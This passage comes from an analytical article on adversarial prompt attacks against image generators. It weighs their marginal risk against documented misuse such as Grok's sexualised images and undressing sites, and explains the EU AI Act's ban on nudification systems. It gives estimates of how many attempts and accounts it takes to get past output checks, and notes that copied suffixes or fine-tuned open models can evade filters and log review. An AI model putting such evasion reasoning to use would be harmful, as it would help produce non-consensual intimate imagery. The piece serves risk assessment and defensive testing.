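watercolours, so the attacker would need about 63,000 accounts. A check that caught only half would allow three per account, and 3,300 accounts would be enough. For someone who needs one picture, the same 95% check is a weaker obstacle, with about a 14% chance that a watercolour gets through before the third block.

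These estimates depend heavily on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues also ran FLIRT, an earlier automated attack, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its success rate was 50.06% with Gemma as the judge, 43.36% with LLaVA Guard and 1.31% with SafeSearch. Someone who needed 10,000 successful prompts would have to try about 20,000 at the Gemma rate and about 763,000 at the SafeSearch rate. SafeSearch covers a narrower range of content, so the right figure depends on which content would do harm.

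### Comparing the two kinds of attack

| | Specific-target attack | Semantic-goal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision the harm requires | High, such as one person, product or place | Low, since any picture in the category will do |
| Number of attempts | Many for each usable picture, but few pictures needed | Few for each picture, but many pictures needed |
| Main cost | Searching for the prompt and sorting the results | Generating the images |
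| Detectability | Low for a single picture, whose content may be harmless in itself | Higher, because a classifier can learn the category and the volume stands out |
| Scale | Limited, since a new target usually needs a new search | Large, since one method can serve many requests |
| Easiest substitute | Editing an existing photo | A model with no filter |

Real harms often require both a broad category of content and a particular target. Blackmail with a fake intimate picture, for example, requires intimate content that depicts a specific victim. Other harms, such as flooding a forum with hateful pictures, require only the category.

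A low success rate is more reassuring about the risk of bulk misuse than about the risk of a single harmful picture. At a 1% success rate per image, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but would need about a million attempts to get 10,000 successes.

### What people misused in 2025 and 2026

The largest documented case involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or about 270,000 a day (444, *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata*, 2026, in Hungarian). X announced restrictions in January.

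Public accounts of this case describe no optimised prompts. Grok briefly allowed people to make such images, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Users who can get an image by asking have no reason to search for an adversarial suffix. Also, the estimate counts "sexualised" images, a broad category that another judge might count differently.

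Other people used tools built for the purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, mapped 181 websites that digitally undress people in photos. The sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444. This suggests that many people sought out tools that need no attack, though the figure doesn't measure how many pictures they made and may count one person more than once.

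In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of such abuse. IWF (2026) counted 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. These figures include only what its analysts found, so the total is unknown, and the key figures don't cover how offenders made the images and videos.

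The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of harms, including fraud, blackmail, defamation and bullying. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% had been the subject of nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images. It notes that users can sometimes bypass safeguards or find tools that have none, but does not report how often each happens. Most of its evidence on fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement.

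None of these sources describes a case that depended on an optimised prompt. This is only moderate evidence that such cases are rare, because incident records seldom include the prompt and victims usually see only the image. But the documented scale of misuse can be explained without optimised prompts.

### How easy the alternatives are

For most people, the main alternative to such attacks is an app or website. The Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* says that users often find apps for undressing people in photos mainly through app stores, and also through search engines. Open-weight models require more skill, but whoever runs one controls its filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors can bypass filters and access limits on such models.

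Someone with a set of example pictures can also fine-tune an open model to produce a particular style or subject. Like a backdoor, this gives more reliable control than a few tokens in a prompt. An adversarial suffix has an advantage only where an attacker can't change the weights.

Removing sexual content from the training data could narrow an attacker's options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as an emerging way to make non-consensual intimate imagery harder to produce. An adversarial suffix can't easily make a model draw something it never learned to draw, although later fine-tuning may teach it.

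The same attack can pose more marginal risk if regulators shut dedicated undressing websites and app stores remove the apps, because a way around a mainstream service's safeguards then becomes more valuable. But on the first day of the European ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to findings by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported by UA.News.

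### What European law requires

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced it by adding two prohibited practices to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material and doesn't require an identifiable person.

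The first prohibition combines a semantic goal with a specific target, because the picture has to fall in a category and show a recognisable individual. It is narrower than the public complaints about Grok. One widely reported example was a fake picture of a politician in a bikini, but the European Union's prohibition excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An image classifier can't measure compliance on its own because it can't tell from the image whether the person consented.

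A company may not put a system on the market if making such material is the system's purpose. A general image generator falls under the ban if two further conditions hold:

- Its design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

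The European Union counts foreseeable ways around the safeguards as foreseeable misuse, but doesn't mention adversarial suffixes. Typing a suffix doesn't modify the system, so using a publicly known one probably counts as foreseeable misuse. Retraining the weights looks much more like significant technical modification. Using a suffix that takes a long white-box search to find falls somewhere between these cases. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

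Neither "reproducible" nor "reliably" has a numerical threshold. The closest measure of "reproducible" seems to be the share of new images that pass when the prompt is run with new seeds. A single success after 10,000 attempts would be weak evidence of a reproducible outcome, but a prompt that works half the time on new seeds would be strong evidence. Reports of misuse also matter, because a provider who learns of a working prompt and does nothing may fail in its duty to correct the problem.

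The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) advises that the practical issue for general-purpose tools is whether a provider can show that its safeguards are adequate. A provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show this. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, list measures such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A test of the prompt filter alone covers only one of these measures.

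Organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material, so accidental output doesn't count. The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from the duties it places on users, but criminal law can still apply to them. The Brussels Times reports that fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement is uneven so far. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven countries had only temporary appointments. The Commission started with distributors, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps.

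Testers also face legal risk. The European Union accepts legitimate red-teaming for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence, so anyone planning a test that could produce such material needs legal advice first. Harmless stand-ins, such as the banned watercolours above, let a tester measure most of the steering without that risk.

A safeguard failure may breach the ban even if its marginal risk is low, meaning it adds almost no harm to the world. The ban's conditions concern what a provider's own system can do, and none of them makes an exception for pictures that are available elsewhere.

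### How much these attacks add

The best argument for concern is that one person's search can help many others. MMP-Attack's suffixes worked on clean prompts that the search had never used, so an unskilled user could copy a suffix that took skill to find. Attackers may also target a closed service because it produces better pictures than any model they can download. The adversarial text might hide the request from anyone reading the logs, and most victims would never learn of it, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't show that misuse isn't happening. Comparison with plain prompting doesn't apply when a third party alters a model, because the users who get the wrong picture never wanted it.

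The argument that these attacks add little misuse risk is based on what people have actually done. Millions of sexualised images came from a chatbot that allowed them, and millions of people visited sites that make such images from just a photo. An optimised suffix can't supply the likeness of a particular private person. For bulk material, an output check removes most of the benefit of an attack, and people with an unfiltered model don't need one.

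The second argument is stronger on present evidence for optimised text typed by someone who wants the picture. It doesn't apply to altered weights. It also doesn't apply to fluent, harmless-looking prompts that get past a service's filters, because these take little skill to write and automated attacks that write them have had measurable success on recent models.

Providers could test this conclusion directly, because they have the prompts behind reported images. They could count how many contain optimised text and how many are ordinary requests that a filter missed. A rise in the share of optimised prompts after the dedicated sites closed would be good evidence that steering had become worth the effort.
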